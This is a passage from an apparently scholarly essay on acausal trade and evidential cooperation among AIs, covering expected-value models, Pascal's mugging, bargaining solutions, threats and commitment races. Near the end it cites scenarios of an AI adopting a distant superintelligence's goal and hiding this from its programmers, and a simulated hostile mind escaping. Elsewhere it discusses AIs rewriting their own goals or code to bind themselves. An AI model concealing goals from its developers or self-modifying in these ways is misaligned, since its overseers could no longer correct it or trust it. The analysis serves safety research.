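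These obstacles compound. If there is a 50% chance each that a partner exists, that it trades if it exists, that its goals are compatible, and that both sides have the same idea of fairness, then *q* is about 0.06. In Armstrong's formula, the gross gain is then about 0.002, or 1/256 of the gain from a partner that is certain to do its part.

Agents with unusual goals do especially badly in acausal trade. Few distant agents will do anything for them, and they have little reason to help distant agents, because their own choices have almost no bearing on what those agents expect from anyone. If most agents had unusual goals, there might be no acausal trade at all.

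Armstrong argues that the number of potential partners might be so absurdly large that a lot of trade happens despite all this. He thinks such a number is probably necessary because so much guesswork is involved, and he warns that an agent's estimates of partners it has only imagined could easily be biased.

How much having many partners helps depends on whether the AI can model them together. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance of existing and doing its part, so that trading with one has an expected gain of 0.00005 before subtracting the resources used for modeling. Suppose also that each model uses resources worth 0.02. If one model covers every partner, the AI breaks even with 400 partners. If each partner needs a separate model, the AI loses 0.01995 per partner, so adding partners increases the total loss.

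The AI needs far fewer partners if the same act can help all of them. An agent that likes staples and an agent that likes green things both gain from green staples. Suppose A can provide *x* units to every partner using the resources it would need to provide *x* units to one, and each partner can do the same. With *n* partners, the gross gain is then (*qn*)²/2. When *q* is 1%, the AI needs only 20 partners to recover the resources it spent on the model. Armstrong notes that gains grow faster than the number of partners only with overlaps like this. Otherwise, they are proportional to it.

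Each civilisation may not need to do more modelling as the number of civilisations grows. In the discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, a commenter worried that trade might break down because no civilisation could simulate all the others, so some could free-ride. Someone replied that if every civilisation simulated a million others, each would appear in a million simulations on average, no matter how many civilisations there were.

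But most of the civilisations that A simulates would not simulate A. A would therefore have to reward B for being generous to C, and rely on some other civilisation to reward A. The reply suggested that this could be stable if each civilisation helped only those it saw helping others, but left open whether civilisations could reach that arrangement.

A larger population also doesn't make a trade worthwhile if it fails Treutlein's condition, because population size cancels out of that condition. It still cancels out when the modelling cost is included, if each agent of the AI's own kind has to build its own model. The right-hand side then becomes p(*t* | *t*) × (*L* + *F*), and doubling the population doubles both the total modelling cost and the total benefit.

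### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

The least likely partners may also dominate the calculations of an AI that multiplies probabilities by payoffs. Suppose one possible partner has a 10⁻¹² chance of existing and would return 10¹⁵ units in exchange for 1 unit. The expected return is 1,000 units. A second partner has only a 10⁻²⁰ chance of existing but would return 10³⁰ units, so the expected return is 10 billion units. If the AI can always think of a less likely partner with an even larger expected return, it will neglect every realistic trade.

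Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until even a tiny chance of repayment seems to justify handing over the wallet. An acausal trader can face the same problem without a mugger, because it comes up with the offers itself.

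The double decrease does not rule out trade with unlikely partners, because a larger exchange can make up for a lower probability. If each side can produce *V* units for the other instead of 1, the gross gain in Armstrong's model becomes (*qV*)²/2, so it stays the same when *q* is a hundred times smaller and *V* is a hundred times larger. With *q* at 0.01, the gain is 0.005 if *V* is 10 and 50 if *V* is 1,000, provided that the agents have the resources to give that much.

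An AI might protect itself from extortion by changing its goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers an AI that wants paperclips and meets an agent claiming to control an infinite universe. The agent threatens to wipe out paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a small amount of resources. The AI will comply even if it thinks the chance of the agent doing this is only 10⁻¹². It might therefore rewrite its goals so that giving in would no longer be the best choice.

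One such change would be to cap how much any outcome can be worth. But if the cap applies to the total value across all universes, it can also remove the motive for ordinary trade. In a large world, an AI might already expect so many paperclips to exist that the total is close to the cap, so it would gain almost nothing from more.

The AI could instead ignore any probability below some cutoff, but its conclusion would then depend on how finely it divided up the possibilities. Suppose there are a billion kinds of potential partner, at most one of which exists, and each has a one-in-ten-billion chance of existing. An AI that rounded each of these chances down to zero would conclude that it had no partner, although the chance that it had one was 10%.

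Robin Hanson suggested that agents should be especially sceptical of any hypothesis that gives them control over an enormous payoff. If a distant civilisation had 10³⁰ units to give away, many agents would probably be competing for them, so the chance that the payoff depended on any one of them would be very small. Yudkowsky objected that this reasoning might lead someone to reject such a payoff even when the evidence for it was overwhelming. That objection is weaker for acausal trade, because the trader has no direct evidence about its partner to ignore.

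Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, offers a rule that doesn't require expected values. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. Under the rule, an agent should choose an option that dominates the alternatives. Considered alone, a gamble rarely dominates a safe option, because it usually carries a greater risk of yielding nothing. But an agent that cares about the total value in the world is already very unsure what that total is. Tarsney shows that with enough of this background uncertainty, many gambles with higher expected value than the safe option also dominate it.

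An AI that wants as many forests as possible in a large world would have a lot of background uncertainty. Under Tarsney's rule, it could have to accept a trade with a moderately unlikely partner, for the same reasons as an AI that maximises expected value. But it wouldn't have to accept a trade whose advantage depended on a sufficiently small chance of an extreme payoff. The cutoff for that chance depends on the AI's background uncertainty, so it can differ between agents.

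Any solution to the problem has an unattractive consequence. Beckstead and Thomas (2021), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three flaws. It may be reckless, and recommend giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough. It may be timid, and allow an agent to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may be non-transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

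The threshold √(2*F*) applies to an AI that maximises expected value, a policy that is reckless if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. A timid AI could turn down a trade well above the threshold, because spending resources on the model makes it slightly more likely to end up with less than it started with.

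## Could an AI skip the modelling and rely on similarity?

An AI that relies on correlation instead of reciprocity doesn't have to model any particular partner, so it avoids the effort that makes many reciprocal trades not worthwhile. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the fullest version of this idea. Oesterheld introduced it in 2017 as "multiverse-wide superrationality", applying Hofstadter's argument about similar reasoners to agents in distant parts of a large world.

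### From one choice to a shared policy

The argument has four steps:

1. A large world contains many agents that reason about cooperation in much the same way as the AI.
2. Many of these agents have different goals from the AI's. A rule such as EDT tells an agent how to choose between options but not what to want, so agents that share the rule can want very different things.
3. The AI's choice is evidence about theirs. If its reasoning leads it to help agents with other goals, similar reasoning has probably led other agents to help too, and some of them will be helping the AI's goal.
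4. If the extra help it can expect is worth more than what it gives up, the AI should help.

A CDT agent rejects the last step because its choice doesn't cause anyone else to help. The argument works under EDT, FDT and most other theories that recommend cooperating with a copy.

These agents will rarely have the same options. One might be able to plant forests and another to prove theorems, so it isn't obvious which of their actions correspond. Oesterheld argues that the agents' choices of policy correlate, so each should pursue a compromise goal, a weighted sum of the goals of everyone whose decisions correlate with its own. An AI that wants staples but lives in a universe ideal for forests would then grow forests. The agents could still disagree about the weights.

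Under this policy, agents usually don't need to coordinate. If each universe contributes separately to an agent's total, as it does for an AI that wants as many forests as possible, the compromise also splits into a separate part for each universe. Each agent can then do its part without knowing what the others are doing. This fails for a goal such as having at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis somewhere, because a second proof adds nothing.

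An agent can't use the correlation to get help without helping in return. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is for everyone to cooperate except people named Dennis. Dennis chooses this policy because it benefits him, but another player, Dana, has an equally good reason to exempt people named Dana. His choice is therefore evidence that the others are exempting themselves, not that they are helping him.

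### Help without anything in return

ECL can work even when no two agents can help each other. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. Helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives 3 units to the recipient. No pair can trade, because the recipient can't help the helper in return. But if A's decision to help B is evidence that C will help A, and raises the probability of that by 50 percentage points, then A has reason to help B, since A gives up 1 unit and expects 1.5 units in return.

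A also has nothing to verify. Its own decision is its evidence about C, and checking on C afterwards wouldn't change that evidence. A doesn't need to simulate C either, because it relies on C reasoning similarly, not on C having predicted A.

Many distant agents might never have considered ECL and would give nothing to anyone. Oesterheld argues that this doesn't matter if enough agents remain. Even if 99.99% of agents are uncorrelated with the AI, the rest could number in the billions. If the AI's decision to help makes each of a billion agents 1 percentage point more likely to help, the AI can expect 10 million more helpers.

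But not every correlation is a reason to act. In a standard objection to EDT, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum protects against the abscesses, but gum-chewers die of them more often because they usually have the gene. Avoiding gum just to get better news about one's genes would be silly. Oesterheld replies that this correlation comes from a gene that influences the choice, whereas the correlation in ECL comes from two agents working through the same problem. Even an EDT agent might chew the gum, because a decision based on having read the medical study is weak evidence about whether the gene would have made it want gum.

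The same reasoning limits which agents an AI can influence through ECL. If it helps others because it accepts the argument for ECL, its choice gives it no evidence about how agents that reject the argument will act.

### When the numbers favour helping

Suppose helping costs an AI 1 unit of value. There are *n* correlated agents with other goals, and each gives the AI *b* units if it helps. If the AI's helping raises each agent's probability of helping by *c*, the AI expects to receive *n* × *c* × *b* more units. It gains if

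*n* × *c* × *b* > 1.

With 1,000 agents, a *c* of 1 percentage point and a *b* of 3, the AI expects 30 units in return for 1. In a larger world, the benefit from each agent can be tiny. With a billion agents and the same *c*, the AI expects 10 units even if each helper gives it only a millionth of a unit.

This reasoning multiplies a small probability by a large number, as Pascal's mugging does, but Oesterheld points out an important difference. If each of a million balls in a box independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Similarly, if the correlations with different agents are mostly independent, the AI can be confident that some extra agents help. If instead there were a small chance that its choice reflected everyone's and a large chance that it reflected nobody's, it would be relying on an unlikely outcome.

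The AI still has to estimate what other agents want. Oesterheld thinks weak evidence about this is available, mainly from the evolution of minds and cultures. The AI needs a rough idea of which goals are common, but it doesn't need to know any particular agent's goals. The help it receives also depends on other agents' estimates, so if they misdirect half of the help meant for its goal, *b* falls by half. It also falls if helpers spread their efforts over many agents that never help anyone.

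Some broad estimates are easier to make, such as that most agents that pursue a goal would rather have more resources than fewer. Lukas Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL* (2023), suggests that far more agents may dislike suffering than share any one detailed vision of a good future. If ten times as many agents shared a person's concern about suffering as shared their vision of a good future, but correlated with that person half as strongly, ECL would raise the value of work against suffering fivefold relative to work towards that future.

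### The agents that share the AI's goals

The calculation so far leaves out agents that share the AI's goals. When these agents make the same choice as the AI, whatever they give up counts as a loss to the AI, as in Treutlein's condition.

Suppose there are also 1,000 agents with the same goals as the AI, and its choice raises each one's probability of helping by *s*. Each gives up 1 unit of value if it helps. The AI still expects 30 units from agents with other goals, but its expected losses depend on *s*:

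| Increase in each like-minded agent's probability of helping (*s*) | Expected gain | Expected loss, including the AI's own | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1 | +29 |
| 1 point | 30 | 11 | +19 |
| 2.9 points | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 points | 30 | 101 | −71 |
| 50 points | 30 | 501 | −471 |

The AI loses by cooperating if its correlation with agents that share its goals is more than about three times as strong as its correlation with other agents. In a world a million times larger, the AI's own sacrifice would be negligible, but the break-even ratio would still be about three, because the gains and losses from everyone else would grow by the same factor. A large world makes it easy to satisfy *n* × *c* × *b* > 1, but cooperation is worthwhile only if the AI also correlates strongly enough with agents that have different goals.

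Oesterheld also works through a case where this problem doesn't arise, because all the agents are perfectly correlated and have different goals. Each agent can either produce some value for itself or produce a different amount for each of *k* randomly chosen agents. If everyone helps, each agent is chosen *k* times on average, so helping is better whenever *k* times the benefit to each recipient is more than the value an agent could produce for itself. Agents then give their own goals no special priority.

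Forethought's million galaxy owners are in a similar position. An owner who switches from simulations of themselves to the shared good gives up 1 unit of value and gains a thousandth of a unit for each other owner who also switches. Switching is therefore worthwhile if it raises every other owner's probability of switching by more than about 0.1 percentage points. The threshold is this low because nobody else values simulations of that owner, so the owner loses nothing when others switch. If many distant copies of the owner valued the same simulations, their losses would count too.

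The AI's choice could also be evidence that some agents will do the opposite. Oesterheld doubts that this matters much, because learning that one agent cooperates should normally make it seem more likely that others will too. A large group of agents also can't all do the opposite of one another. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. Among a million agents, the average covariance between two agents' choices can be as high as 0.25 but no lower than about −0.00000025. A particular agent could still be unusual, so this limit doesn't rule the problem out.

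### Deals between unequal agents

In *Asymmetric ECL* (2023), Finnveden works out when a deal could benefit two agents that differ in how much they can do for each other and in how strongly they think their choices are linked. He proposes that each agent consider the same general procedure, which is to look for a joint policy that every participant would expect to gain from, then do its part. Agents with very different options can all decide whether to follow this procedure, so their decisions can correlate even if their actions are nothing alike.

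In one of his examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount. Each thinks the other is 50 percentage points more likely to follow the procedure if they follow it themselves. Alice's choice changes what she expects of Bob, but it doesn't cause him to act. She expects to gain if Bob's payment is more than $2, because half of it is then more than the $1 she spends. Bob expects to gain if he pays less than $2.50, half of the $5 he would get from Alice. A payment of about $2.33 gives both an expected gain of about $0.17.

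Finnveden then considers a large world with many paperclip-making AIs and many staple-making AIs. Each paperclip AI can give up one paperclip to make six staples, and each staple AI can give up one staple to make one paperclip. An AI that follows the procedure makes each AI with the other goal 10 percentage points more likely to follow it, and each AI with its own goal 20 points more likely.

Suppose there are equal numbers of both kinds, and each staple AI makes *k* paperclips for every paperclip that a paperclip AI gives up. For each pair of one paperclip AI and one staple AI, a paperclip AI expects to gain 0.1 × *k* and lose 0.2 × 1, so it benefits if *k* is above 2. A staple AI expects to gain 0.1 × 6 and lose 0.2 × *k*, so it benefits if *k* is below 3. Both kinds therefore benefit if *k* is between 2 and 3.

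If at least one side can adjust how much it gives, a deal is possible when

(*c*AB × *c*BA) / (*c*AA × *c*BB) × (*g*A × *g*B) / (*l*A × *l*B) > 1.

A and B are the two kinds of agent. The term *c*AB is how much an agent of kind A thinks its choice raises each B agent's probability of following the procedure, and the other *c* terms follow the same pattern. The *g* terms are what each kind gains when an agent of the other kind does its part, and the *l* terms are what each kind gives up per agent. In the example, the result is 0.01/0.04 × 6 = 1.5, so a deal is possible. If correlation within each kind were 25 points instead of 20, the result would be 0.96 and no deal would be possible.

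The numbers of agents cancel out because the terms can be unequal. If paperclip AIs were a hundred times as common, *k* would have to be between 200 and 300. A deal could still fail if the two sides disagreed about how common each kind of AI is. Each AI could take its own existence as evidence that its kind is common, so both sides could be convinced that they were in the majority.

The correlations enter the formula once for each side, so weak correlations between the two kinds reduce the scope for trade twice. If each kind correlates with the other only a tenth as strongly as with its own, the first fraction is 0.01, so the efficiency gains must multiply to more than 100. In the earlier example of universes rich in time or space, an agent could give up 1 unit to provide 10. If both agents could do that, their gains would multiply to 100, and they would only break even.

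Some agents may also prefer that nobody cooperates. Finnveden describes a game in which two players each have a button that costs the presser $1, takes $1 from a third player, and gives $3 to the other player in the pair. If both press, they gain $2 each and the third player loses $2. The third player has a button that costs it $1 and gives $1 to each of the others. If all three press, the total gain is only $3, which is too little for the first two to keep their $2 each and also compensate the third. The first two would do better by cooperating without the third player, and a general rule of cooperating with everyone doesn't resolve this conflict.

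### How much do agents with different goals correlate?

Finnveden thinks the case for helping people with other values is stronger because the argument for ECL hardly depends on what a person values. But a person's choice may be particularly strong evidence about people who closely resemble them, and those people probably share their values. Weighing both, he estimates that his choices provide at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his.

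He is less confident about aliens and AIs. He would be surprised if ECL recommended giving random aliens' values more than half the weight of his own. He thinks human decisions are less likely to be evidence about distant misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with what their makers wanted, because those AIs' minds probably differ from human minds even more than aliens' do.

An exception could arise if few evolved beings followed EDT but many AIs did. An EDT-following human might then correlate more with the average AI than with the average human. But as Finnveden notes, those AIs would have little influence over humans, since most humans wouldn't follow EDT. The AIs would then have less to gain from a deal.

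In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents may be much more strongly correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He thinks this is a reason to doubt that ECL should change what humans and early AIs do, and probably what advanced superintelligences do too. He later commented that the argument "basically holds up", though he didn't consider the topic very important.

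The way an AI applies ECL could produce this pattern. Suppose an AI that wants forests decides to help only after calculating how many forests other agents could grow. Other AIs that want forests will do much the same calculation, so its decision is strong evidence about theirs. An AI that wants staples will do a different calculation and may reach the opposite conclusion.

Defenders of ECL reply that agents could commit, before doing such calculations, to promoting the combined goals of everyone who makes the same commitment. The question of whether to commit looks much the same to an agent that wants forests as to one that wants staples, so their answers could be closely linked. Defenders also expect successful reasoners to converge on similar methods. This reply works only if agents across the world independently find the same commitment natural and can keep it. If one agent asks whether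 to help everyone and another asks whether helping will produce more forests, their answers may be only weakly linked.

In a 2023 essay, Jim Buhler argues that two agents whose decisions are linked usually share an origin, which will also have shaped their values. For example, Alice's decisions after lunch are much more likely to be linked to her decisions before lunch than to those of a stranger elsewhere in the multiverse who accepts ECL. Agents who share a decision theory must also form similar beliefs from similar evidence for their decisions to be linked. Even Alice's mood, or who explains the argument to her, might change her decision.

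If he is right, ECL requires the modelling it seemed to avoid. Alice would need to know the values of the particular agents linked to her, and those agents might not be typical of everyone who practises ECL. Finding this out could take extremely accurate simulations that use more resources than the cooperation would gain. Without them, she could easily help the wrong agents. Buhler adds that the essay states his views more strongly than he held them, and that it doesn't necessarily reflect his current views.

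The objection may apply less to AIs. A human can't easily separate her way of reasoning from the experiences that shaped her values, but developers could train two copies of one AI model to pursue different goals. If the training left their reasoning about cooperation intact, their choices could remain closely linked. Passing states such as hunger, which can change a human's decision, are also unlikely to affect an AI's. However, most of the possible partners in a large world are AIs built by unrelated civilisations, and these wouldn't share a common origin.

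### Beliefs that nobody can check

Even two highly capable AIs might disagree about how strongly their choices are correlated. Suppose two such AIs, Alice and Bob, can read each other's code but can't predict what the other will do. Alice thinks that if she commits to cooperating, Bob will probably defect. Bob would actually cooperate, but Alice never makes the commitment, so she never finds out that she was wrong.

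An AI can discover that many of its other beliefs are wrong. For example, it may find a proof that shows it made a bad prediction about a mathematical statement. But it can't check a belief about what would follow from an act in this way unless it performs the act. Two AIs could therefore agree about all the mathematics either can verify and still have very different beliefs about their influence on each other. If Alice thinks her choice is strong evidence about Bob's, but Bob thinks his is only weak evidence about hers, they may fail to cooperate.

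In ordinary interactions, Alice could occasionally cooperate at random and see what happens. This might reveal a better outcome, but it could also disrupt cooperation that was already working. Alice would learn nothing by trying this across universes, because she couldn't observe Bob's response to either choice. She also couldn't settle the disagreement by talking to him.

Some beliefs about correlation are still more reasonable than others. If two programs are identical and receive the same input, they will give the same output, however little feedback they get. Alice might also learn about correlations from similar agents nearby and apply what she learns to distant ones. But an AI whose estimate is mostly guesswork could be wrong by more than the margin that makes a deal worthwhile. In Finnveden's paperclip example, raising the correlation within each kind from 20 to 25 points rules out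 a deal.

### Learning too much

An EDT agent can influence only things it doesn't yet know about. In Oesterheld's game, for example, the agent loses its influence over the other players' choices once the postal worker reveals them. A superintelligence that studies other civilisations to find out what they want may also learn how they behave, and its own choice will then give it less evidence about what they do.

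Suppose an AI has no initial view about how common helping is and treats its own choice as one more observation from the same population. After observing *N* simulated agents, its choice changes its estimate for the next agent by 1/(*N* + 3), which is 1 percentage point after 97 observations but only 0.01 points after 9,997. In the example with 1,000 agents that each gave 3 units, the expected return from helping would fall from 30 units to 0.3, less than the 1 unit the AI gives up.

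A larger world could make up for this, because the AI would have more agents to influence. If learning weakened the AI's correlation with all agents by the same proportion, whether or not they shared its goals, the balance between gains and losses would hardly change. But an AI that mostly studied agents with other goals could lose its influence over them while staying closely correlated with agents that shared its goals, which would make helping more likely to lose value overall.

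The AI could also learn too much about itself to rely on similarity. If it could read its own code and predict that it was going to help, helping would give it no further evidence about anyone else. Accepting ECL can cause a similar problem. An AI might resemble another agent in every respect except that it has just accepted ECL and the other has not. To rely on their similarity, it needs reason to think that the other agent is working through the same argument and that their conclusions are linked.

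As in the postal game, Oesterheld proposes that agents adopt an updateless policy before they learn anything that could break the correlation. An AI could decide in advance to keep helping after learning how other civilisations behave. This would stop later information from breaking the correlation, but an AI may already have learned a lot from its training by the time it considers the question. To adopt the policy then, it would have to act on a view of the world it no longer held, and other agents might choose a different starting point.

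Finnveden notes that no formalised decision theory is immune to harm from learning information. He suggests it might be better to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and their developers are more competent.

### Should people encourage AIs to practise ECL?

Oesterheld thinks perhaps the most important practical implication of ECL is to make sure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory. Those AIs would be better than people at working out what distant agents value. Finnveden adds that they would decide directly how to use the resources of space, whereas people today can mostly just influence who makes those decisions and how. He estimates that ECL could make it about 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to work on getting misaligned AIs to treat alien civilisations well.

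Defenders of ECL argue that agents don't need a large absolute influence for ECL to be worthwhile. If all of an AI's correlations were ten times weaker than it thought, its gains and losses in a large enough world would both shrink tenfold, so it should make the same choice. They also reject the objection that an AI's choices might have strange and unpredictable links to distant events, because any such links would exist whether or not the AI practises ECL.

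It is less clear what developers should do. They could try to build in a decision theory that recommends ECL, but these theories still have unsolved problems, and a mistake could affect how an AI uses enormous resources. They could instead aim to make AIs competent at philosophy and let them settle decision theory before making any irreversible commitments. That would keep ECL available without anyone having to decide now whether it works, but an AI that studied the question might learn too much to benefit from ECL. The Center on Long-Term Risk and its predecessor carried out some of the research on ECL, but the Center's *Overview* of that research says the subject isn't currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

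## Could disputes over terms, or fear of threats, make refusal the better policy?

Armstrong's model assumes that two traders benefit equally, but real traders would have to settle the terms without exchanging offers. Two agents could both think a trade is worthwhile and still fail to make it because each has a different division of the gains in mind.

### Dividing the gains

Suppose A and B can produce 10 units of value between them if they cooperate, and nothing if they don't. They can divide the 10 units in any way by adjusting how much each does for the other. A standard way to choose the division is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. It starts from the *disagreement point*, the outcome that the bargainers take as given if they reach no deal, and selects the division that maximizes the product of their gains over that point. A 9–1 split gives a product of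 9, a 6–4 split gives 24 and a 5–5 split gives 25, so each agent gets 5.

A different disagreement point leads to a different division:

| If there is no deal | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both get nothing | 5 | 5 |
| A gets 4 and B gets nothing | 7 | 3 |
| A gets nothing and B loses 4 | 7 | 3 |

In the second row, A can produce 4 units alone, so the deal adds only 6 units, which the two share equally. In the third row, A can't produce anything alone but will destroy 4 units of B's value if there is no deal. This threat raises A's share by as much as the ability to produce 4 units alone does.

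Treutlein thinks agents that can't communicate might converge on the Nash bargaining solution because it is easy to find. Economists can derive it from a few simple axioms and from models in which impatient bargainers take turns making offers. If one agent looks for a simple rule and finds this one, similar agents may find it too. He describes this as a judgement about psychology rather than a theorem.

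But there are other simple rules. Suppose B has no use for more than 5 units and the disagreement point is zero for both. The Nash solution is still 5–5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have received, which is 10 for A and 5 for B, so A gets 6.67 and B gets 3.33. If A insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B on the Nash solution, together they claim 11.67 units when only 10 are available.

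The harm from disagreeing over terms depends on why the agents cooperate. In a reciprocal trade, A helps only if it predicts that B will accept its terms, so incompatible demands prevent the trade. In ECL, agents that disagree about how to weight everyone's goals still help each other, though Treutlein proves that they usually waste some of the possible gains. In the earlier example with square-root returns, sharing evenly raised each AI's total from 1 to 1.41. If each AI counts its own goal twice as heavily as the other's, it spends 80% of its resources on its own goal and both get 1.34. They lose only about 18% of the gain, so ECL can still produce gains despite a moderate disagreement about terms.

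### Too many possible bargains

Treutlein asks which outcomes agents could rationally settle on if they treat their own choices as evidence about others'. He uses the idea of a *dependency equilibrium*, a set of beliefs about what everyone will do under which each agent's action has the best expected outcome, given the evidence that action gives about what the others will do. He proves that any outcome can arise in such an equilibrium if every agent does at least as well as it would if they all pursued their own goals.

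In the second row of the table, 9–1 and 5–5 splits are therefore both equilibria. If both agents believe that choosing any terms except 9–1 is evidence that the other won't cooperate, 9–1 is the best choice for both. The same is true of 5–5 if they hold the corresponding belief about 5–5. Mutual non-cooperation is also an equilibrium. The theory shows that many bargains are possible, but the agents need some other reason to expect any particular one.

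Agents also have to agree on who is included. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents get 3 units each if they don't cooperate. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67. But the third can do little for the first two, who could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they have a good reason to leave it out.

In another of his examples, three agents have no stable bargain that they all prefer to no cooperation. Without cooperation, the first two agents get 5 each and the third gets 15. The first two can raise their payoffs to 8 each by pursuing a goal they share, which leaves the third with 5. No outcome gives 8 to each of the first two and 15 to the third, so either the pair or the third agent always has reason to reject the deal.

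Treutlein shows that a stable bargain exists if each universe contributes separately to an agent's total and agents take a more pessimistic view of what happens when they are left out. The third agent would then accept less than 15, because it couldn't count on the other two never cooperating. But all three would have to adopt the same pessimistic disagreement point, again without discussing it.

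### Threats

An AI that models distant agents to find out what they would trade for may also find out how they could hurt it. Suppose A wants forests, and B's universe contains forests worth 20 units to A. B would lose 1 unit by burning them and gain nothing from the fire. But B would gain 5 units if A, to save the forests, gave up 5 units to advance B's goal. B can't send A a demand, so A learns of the threat only by predicting B, and B decides whether to make it by predicting A.

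The argument for refusing all threats is that B has no reason to burn the forests unless it expects the threat to work. If A gives in with probability *p*, and B burns the forests whenever A refuses, B expects 5*p* − (1 − *p*) units, which is positive only if *p* is above 1/6. If B can predict that A always refuses, it leaves the forests alone, and A loses nothing by its policy.

The argument is weaker if B has no model of A in particular. Suppose B estimates that 30% of agents like A give in. Threatening all of them then earns B an average of 0.8 units per agent, and A loses 20 units if it refuses but only 5 if it pays. Refusing might still be worthwhile for A as evidence that similar agents refuse too. A CDT agent would rarely pay in either case, for the same reason that it would rarely trade.

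The best-known example of such a threat is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help to build it. The standard reply is that the AI would gain nothing by punishing them once it existed, and that people can't model it in enough detail for the threat to work.

An agent that refuses threats has to recognise them, and Treutlein notes that the distinction between extortion and fair trade depends on which outcome counts as the default. Suppose B will leave the forests standing if A helps it. This is an ordinary trade if B would otherwise have cleared the land for factories, because B is giving something up for A, but it is a threat if B would otherwise have left the forests alone. A can't observe what B would otherwise have done, and B has an incentive to become the kind of agent that would have cleared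 the forests anyway.

The choice of disagreement point can leave a player worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In one of Treutlein's games, two players get 3 units each without cooperation, but the second player can instead take an action that leaves it with 2 units and the first with −3. If the disagreement point is 3 units each, the Nash solution gives both players 4. If it is the threatened outcome, the solution gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75. This split is also a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein suspects that threats matter less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, since nobody makes an explicit threat and rational agents should probably refuse to give in to coercion.

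### Racing to commit

An agent can also improve its terms by binding itself before it knows what others will do. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. If both do this at the same moment, they crash.

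Suppose A and B can each lock in a demand for 9 of the 10 units, or wait and respond to what the other does. If both wait, they get 5 each. If only one locks in its demand, it gets 9 and the other settles for 1. If both do, neither gets anything. When their choices are independent, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to lock in its demand 80% of the time. They then fail to trade 64% of the time and average 1.8 units each.

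The race depends on whether an agent fixes its policy before or after it works out what the other has committed to, not on clock time, so agents in separate universes can take part in it. The agents would collectively benefit from thinking longer before they commit, but each has an incentive to stop early because it may discover a commitment it has to give in to. Kokotajlo adds that bluffing is impossible in acausal bargaining, because the other side is predicting the agent's actual reasoning. Adopting an updateless policy doesn't avoid the problem, since it amounts to making many commitments at once.

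He imagines two AIs that each commit early to punishing bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its limit. Years later they meet and end up at war, although both were trying to protect themselves. Agents that never met could do similar damage if each destroyed things in its own region that the other valued.

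Kokotajlo argues that even a capable AI might not foresee this in time to choose a better commitment, because the pressure to commit comes early, when the AI may not yet be wise enough. An AI can also bind itself far more easily than a human can, by changing its code. He isn't certain the problem is serious, but thinks it could be, especially if acausal trade is real.

Similarity could prevent some races. If A and B were EDT agents that were sure to make the same choice, both would wait and get 5 each. But if A expected B to give way, A would have an incentive to make its decision less like B's.

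In April 2025 the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an AI could avoid being influenced by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw in this proposal, since an AI might imagine the other side by accident while deciding what to commit to. The author still thought the proposal could stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

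### Declining to model others

A cautious AI might decide that the safest policy is not to model distant agents. Suppose it expects to gain 2 units from trade, but thinks that modelling these agents carries a 10% chance of exposing it to a threat that would make it lose 30 units. The expected loss of 3 units exceeds the expected gain, so it does better by not modelling them, even if the modelling itself uses no resources.

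An AI's designers might make this decision for it. The page *distant SIs*, from the website Arbital, recommends designing the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about alien civilisations at all. One risk it describes is that the AI might model a paperclip-maximising superintelligence and conclude that this superintelligence will do something terrible unless the AI adopts the same goal and hides this from its programmers. Another is that a hostile mind simulated in detail might escape the simulation. The page argues that little would be lost by this restriction, because no known task requires such an AI to think about distant superintelligences.

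It also concedes that an AI would naturally start thinking about the subject, for example while considering why humans have seen no aliens. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that it would be easier to make an AI resistant to this kind of manipulation than to keep it from thinking about the subject. An AI might notice a strange block in its own reasoning and correctly infer that its creators put it there. And ignorance protects an AI only from agents that check whether their threats will work. An agent that threatens everyone will harm it anyway.

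An AI could instead trade only under simple norms that many civilisations are likely to find, such as the respect for boundaries that Critch proposes. That would leave less to bargain over and fewer opportunities for threats, but the AI would give up the larger gains that depend on knowing what a particular partner wants.

### Safer ways to bargain

Capable agents might also find ways to make disagreement less harmful. Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should keep the other side from getting more, on average, than the agent thinks is fair. If B thinks 5–5 is fair and A demands 6.67, B can accept with a probability slightly below 75%. A then gets slightly less than 5 on average, so it gains nothing by demanding more than 5, but the two still trade in most cases.

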